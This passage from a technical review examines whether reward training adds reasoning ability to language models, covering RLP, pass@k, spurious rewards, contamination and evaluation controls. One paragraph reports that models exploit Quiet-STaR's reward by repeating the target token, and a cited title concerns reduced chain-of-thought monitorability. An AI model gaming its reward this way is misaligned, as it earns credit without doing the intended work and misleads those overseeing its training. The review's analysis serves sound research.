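A third model, which continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, fell to 10.7%. This model is a weak baseline, because imitating short solutions probably destroyed the long reasoning it had learned from R1. Dong and colleagues do not state that the two methods used equal computation. A comparison with ordinary RLVR using the same computation would have been more useful, and it was possible because the training problems come with solutions.

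### Rewarding a thought by how much it helps

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a model to write thoughts while reading ordinary text, rewarding thoughts that made the real continuation more probable. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without training on that benchmark's problems.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, develop this idea at NVIDIA. The model writes a thought z, and the reward for that thought is

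r = log π_θ(y_t | y_before_t, z) − log π_avg(y_t | y_before_t)

where y_t is the real next token and π_avg is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. An easy token that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 earns only 0.05.

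Like GRPO, RLP compares several thoughts at the same position. Suppose four thoughts give the real token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average model gives it 0.2. The thoughts' rewards are 0.69, 0, 0 and −0.69, with a mean of 0. RLP multiplies each reward's difference from the mean by G/(G − 1), here 4/3, which gives advantages of +0.92, 0, 0 and −0.92. Training then changes the probabilities of the thoughts' tokens. The objective has no separate next-token loss.

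Dong and colleagues warn that models tend to exploit Quiet-STaR's kind of reward by repeating the target token in the thought. But if the model's probabilities without a thought are accurate, merely guessing the token should not earn a positive reward on average. Suppose "steps" has a 40% chance of coming next, and a thought that guesses it raises its probability to 0.9. The reward is log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 when the guess is right and log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.75. Under the right-or-wrong reward in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the same guess earns 0.4 on average, the most possible without new information.

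Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on a small Qwen model and on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. They then gave every version the same imitation training and RLVR. The table shows each version's overall average on mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model and stage | Ordinary pretraining | RLP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before later training | 30.9% | 36.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after later training | 39.9% | 42.5% | 2.6 |
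| Nemotron 12B, before later training | 42.8% | 61.3% | 18.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, after later training | 65.3% | 68.1% | 2.8 |

*RLP* describes the gains as compounding with later training, but the lead shrank by half for one model and by 85% for the other. Ordinary later training therefore also provides much of the early advantage. The 12-billion-parameter model's remaining lead also depends on the decoding method. On science questions, RLP was ahead with greedy decoding (64.5% against 58.9%) but behind when scores were averaged over four random samples (64.8% against 66.9%).

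### What the thoughts cost

RLP uses up to 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens, for each token it learns from. To limit computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained on one random position per document. Much shorter thoughts do not work. With a 64-token limit, training lowered the small model's average from 34.2% to 11.5%.

The two small Qwen models in the table above trained on the same amount of text, so RLP used much more computation. A separate test corrected for this. RLP reached 43.4% after training on 170 million tokens, compared with 35.0% for ordinary pretraining on the same number. Giving ordinary pretraining 6 billion tokens, to match RLP's computation, raised its score to 38.0% and reduced RLP's lead from 8.4 points to 5.3. However, this test ended before imitation training and RLVR.

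The larger model's baseline had the opposite advantage, since it trained on about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary text, while RLP used 250 million. If the ratio of compute per token was the same as in the small test, RLP's 250 million tokens took about as much compute as 9 billion tokens of ordinary training. RLP's 2.8-point lead after all later training is therefore some evidence that thinking during pretraining can be worth the extra compute.

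Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with Reinforcement Pre-Training on the small Qwen model. With equal computation, RLP scored 46.0% in mathematics and 38.8% in science, while Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 36.7% and 34.4%. This was a hard test for the older method, which its developers had tried only on a model that could already reason.

| Method | Extra computation | Comparison with ordinary training |
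|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Little, for extra output layers | About equal cost, in pretraining |
| Trelawney | Little, for slightly longer text | About equal cost, on a finished model |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | Up to 65,536 tokens of thought per predicted token | Same text, no stated match in computation |
| RLP | Up to 32,768 tokens of thought per predicted token | Equal computation in one test, before later training |

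Multi-token prediction is the easiest change to justify because it adds so little overhead. Whether models should write thoughts during pretraining is still unsettled. The evidence comes mainly from models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and each method's developers ran the tests themselves. However, RLP worked nearly as well on ordinary web pages as on text chosen for reasoning (42.1% against 43.4%), which matters for a method meant for pretraining.

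### Ordinary pretraining is still improving

New objectives also have to compete with steady progress in ordinary pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He also reports how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed held-out set of the company's own code.

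Log-perplexity is the average next-token loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models assigned the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

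Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the trend for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically gives the correct token grew by about 2% a year at the old rate and grows by about 17% a year at the new one.

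The cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed it, and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes concerns that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and that the held-out set is small. However, thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

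Much of the longer-term progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, training became 12 times as efficient with newer data and 3.7 times as efficient with newer model designs and training settings. The design changes they describe are to things like the architecture and the optimiser, so this result does not rule out larger gains from a new objective.

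### What a lower loss shows about reasoning

A lower loss is a useful sign of a stronger base model. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower loss is also associated with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

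But pretraining loss is a poor measure of what reward training adds. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. thezvi points out that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its reasoning models improved greatly.

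Conversely, the loss has fallen much faster in 2026, but two broader measures of capability show no similar acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could get better at predicting text without getting equally better at using a long chain of thought.

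Average loss also doesn't show whether a model improved on decisive tokens or only on incidental ones. Losses are even harder to compare when the training objective changes. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, whose loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. The paper raises the same concern about models trained with multi-token prediction. RLP, which drops the next-token loss, could also improve reasoning without improving predictions made without generating a thought first. A fair test of a new objective would therefore give each model the same total computation and the same later training, then compare how many new problems they solve.

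## Testing whether training added ability or only reliability

The number of problems a model solves depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving 47 × 36 from 5% to 90%. The trained model is much more reliable, but the original model, given 64 attempts, would have about a 96% chance of getting the correct answer, 1692, at least once. Training adds ability in a stronger sense only if the trained model solves problems that the original model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

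### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k samples once gives a very noisy estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 2 correct samples in 16 and k = 8, it is C(14, 8) / C(16, 8) = 3,003 / 12,870, or 0.23, so pass@8 is 0.77. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

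The formula above is right on average for any k up to n. Putting the measured success rate of 2/16 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 0.66 here, and this shortcut is too low on average. The formula is least precise near k = n, where a single lucky sample can change a problem's score from 0 to 1.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores when k is large. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, and another always solves ten of them and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at k = 64 the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 10%.

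### What a score at large k leaves open

Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually write a correct solution to any problem that has one. Pass@k is therefore informative only when k is a number of attempts someone could realistically run. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem.

Lucky guesses matter more as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Programming problems are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, because a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by accident.

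The trained model can also use more computation than the base model for the same number of attempts, since reward training often makes solutions longer. A high pass@256 is of little practical use without a way to pick out the correct attempt, and real graders find far fewer correct solutions than a perfect grader would, as the section on step graders showed.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after reward training in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the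 model trained with DAPO led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k increased.

In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The loss of diversity during training explains only part of this drop. When they sampled more randomly from the trained model to match the base model's entropy, the base model still did better at large k.

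They also checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Six reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed clearly above the base model's curve.

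### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same formula but counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If only one of the two correct samples in the example above has sound reasoning, the score at k = 8 drops from 0.77 to 0.50.

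They applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version. The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but by the stricter measure the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500, which the base model mostly solves within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because DAPO's training problems all had integer answers and included no physics.

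Wen and colleagues also explain why a final-answer reward should favour sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, GRPO gives sound solutions a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, if 40% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, the average reward is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. But an unsound solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets +0.92. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but many of those solutions still contained the kind of faulty reasoning that trace error measures.

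The weak point of this reply is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand, but repetition does not remove a consistent bias. If the judge tends to reject brief solutions, for example, it would mark down the base model more. Its verdicts are also hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard AIME problems they examined. Those checks covered so few problems that neither result settles the question. Settling it would require people to read many more of the base model's rare successes.

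### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the argument that runs often end after a few hundred steps, before a model can explore enough to find new methods. The ProRL project trained for longer and, according to Wen and colleagues, found new reasoning patterns but also reported some loss at large k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

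Longer training requires adjustments along the way. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending the first run without changes caused a sharp drop on programming problems. In other runs, progress stopped while the model suddenly moved much further from the reference model. The remedy was to replace the reference model with a copy of the current model and clear the optimiser's stored state.

More steps cannot help with problems that the model never solves, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make some of these problems reachable in three steps:

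1. Sample up to 256 solutions to each problem and record when the first correct one appears.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve at all. A teacher writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model imitates them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still yields some correct solutions.

They repeated this three times with each of five models. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that later training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It does not show that rewards alone can do so, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger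 teacher raises pass@k at large k.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the choices that make a trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The two models then wrote solutions together. At every position, the program compared the two models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. If they differed, it used the trained model's token; otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per solution. Pass@1 reached 18.44%, compared with 10.00% for the base model alone and 19.32% for the trained model alone. The combination therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a confidence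 interval of 77% to 109%.

All the combined solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. To measure the effect of that word, Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with it and then continue alone.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
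| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated tests. Forcing the opening "Alright, I" instead gave a score of only 11.6%. The later tokens added 5.2 points, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6. Using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the 5.2-point gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose.

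The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Imitating this habit with a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may teach a model to notice when its reasoning has gone wrong.

In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens changed ordinary wording, and only 2.2% changed a number. At least by count, correcting slips such as 272 for 282 was a small part of what the trained model did, although one digit can determine whether an answer is correct.

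Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gain from reward training comes from sharpening the base model's distribution, which makes probable solutions even more probable. They used power sampling, which favours solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18–27% of the gain in three pairs of models, while borrowed tokens recovered at least 86% in all three. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. Sharpening in this form therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

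### The same models at 256 attempts

Combining models also changes the results at large k. The table comes from a separate run with 256 to 512 samples per problem.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Token-by-token mixture | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

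The first two rows repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. But the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. Choosing between the two models at random for each complete solution gave only 61.5%, with nearly the same pass@1. The trained model's choices are more useful than its own score at large k suggests, and they can be combined with the base model's variety.

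The mixture's 5.9-point lead over the base model is less certain because its confidence interval just includes zero. The result therefore doesn't show that training produced solutions that the base model can't find. The mixture also requires running both models at every token.

Comparing the models by tokens instead of attempts favours the base model. In the main run, the base model's solutions averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's solutions averaged 6,504, so 256 attempts by the base model use about as many tokens as 128 by the trained model. With those numbers of attempts, the base model leads 61.6% to 57.1%. With 128 attempts for the base model and 64 for the trained model, the two are nearly level. The trained model is still much better for someone who wants only one answer.

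### What changes inside a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states before, during and after reward training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained a single dictionary on states from every stage so that they could follow the same feature throughout. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

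The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. Features linked to a problem's objects and units weakened. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's internal states, without further training. They graded the answers both strictly, requiring the right answer in the required tags, and leniently, ignoring the tags.

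| Model | Right, with tags | Right, tags ignored | Answers with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reward training more than tripled accuracy under strict grading but added 3.3 points under lenient grading, well within the margin of error. Most of the gain under strict grading came from answers that the model could already work out but did not present as required. In one case, the original model correctly reached 7 but lost the point because it left out the required tags.

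After 2,000 further training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which supports the argument that short runs understate what a model can learn from rewards.

In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reward training. The base model solved all 29 at least once when sampled 64 times on each. This supports the view that training mainly made existing solutions more likely, but only for easy problems. The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single samples, so 64 attempts were almost certain to succeed on most of them. The result is weak evidence about competition problems that a base model fails hundreds of times.

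### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rise in accuracy after reward training may have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual answer check with weaker or meaningless signals. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
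| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing (random, half of all solutions) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, though it cannot run the code. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so something besides the amount of code must also have changed.

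Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can train a model. Random advantages cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping leaves a bias towards behaviour that was already probable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

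Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the starting model matters even when everything else is equal. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected text. They trained both on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. When the solutions came from the earlier version, that version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A researcher who had done only that run, or published only the best one, would have reported a 66.5-point gain from a reward that contained no information.

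The control is to repeat the training with random rewards, changing nothing else, and to use several random seeds and more than one family of models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did the first part, the random-reward run, while testing a new kind of grader. On 60 AIME problems, training with rewards based on checked answers raised the score by 3.4 points, while random rewards raised it by 0.1, so the real rewards were responsible for the improvement there.

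### Test problems seen in pretraining

A model may have read the test problems, and perhaps their solutions, during pretraining. Reward training can then make it better at recalling them. Gupta and Joshi describe a check in which researchers give a model the first 60% of each problem and see whether it can write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards also helped this Qwen model much more on MATH-500 than on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data was collected.

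The best control for contamination is to test on problems written after the model's pretraining or newly generated by a program. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares correct, random and inverted rewards, and finds that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test. But contamination probably does not fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also saw such gains on newly generated problems.

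*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it links to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Real learning would produce the same pattern, so this method cannot distinguish leaked questions from ones the model learned to solve.

### Formatting and weak baselines

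Comparing strict and lenient grades, as Du and colleagues did, is the natural control for formatting. In one of their runs, training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3. Most of what carried over was the answer format, though the strict score alone would have suggested that skill at school problems had carried over to harder ones. Another useful comparison is a training run that rewards only the format, like the one in the last row of the *Spurious Rewards* table.

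Gains from training look larger than they are when the starting model is badly prompted. The section on running reinforcement learning described a model whose apparent gain shrank from about 32 points to 7 with a better prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. Prompting alone could therefore have produced most of the 29-point gain that Shao and colleagues got from training with correct rewards. The paper also reports that reward training added something beyond formatting and prompting.

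Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the pre-training-run scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with the model developers' official figures and with standardised evaluations. They argue that if training is claimed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Du and colleagues compared training with prompting in this way.

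| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, worked examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reward training, question only | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| After reward training, worked examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

Worked examples provided 97% of the gain from reward training on GSM8K, but only 36% on the harder MATH-500. The same training could therefore appear to add very little or a lot, depending on the benchmark.

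| Possible false positive | Control |
|---|---|
| The model improves with almost any reward | The same training with random rewards, several seeds and another model family |
| The model saw the test in pretraining | Newer or freshly generated problems, and a test of whether it can complete the old ones |
| Answers are only easier to read automatically | Grading with and without the required format |
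| The starting model had a poor prompt | Official scores and worked examples in the prompt |
| Right answers at large k are lucky | Reading the solutions, or programming problems with strong tests |
| One model uses more computation | Comparing scores at equal total tokens |

### From small open models to leading systems

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say studies focus on small and medium-sized models because of the high cost of reward training. The choice of model probably affects the answer. A weak base model produces few correct solutions for training to build on, and short runs on problems the model already sometimes solves give it little chance to learn anything new. Larger models trained for longer on more varied problems could behave differently.

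Leading laboratories have the models and computation to test whether training added ability or only reliability, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to attribute their 2026 mathematical results to one method. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, cannot be a memorised answer because no earlier proof existed. Better pretraining, reward training, long searches with many attempts and guidance from a mathematician could all have contributed. To separate their effects, outsiders would need the base model's results on the same problem with the same budget and help.
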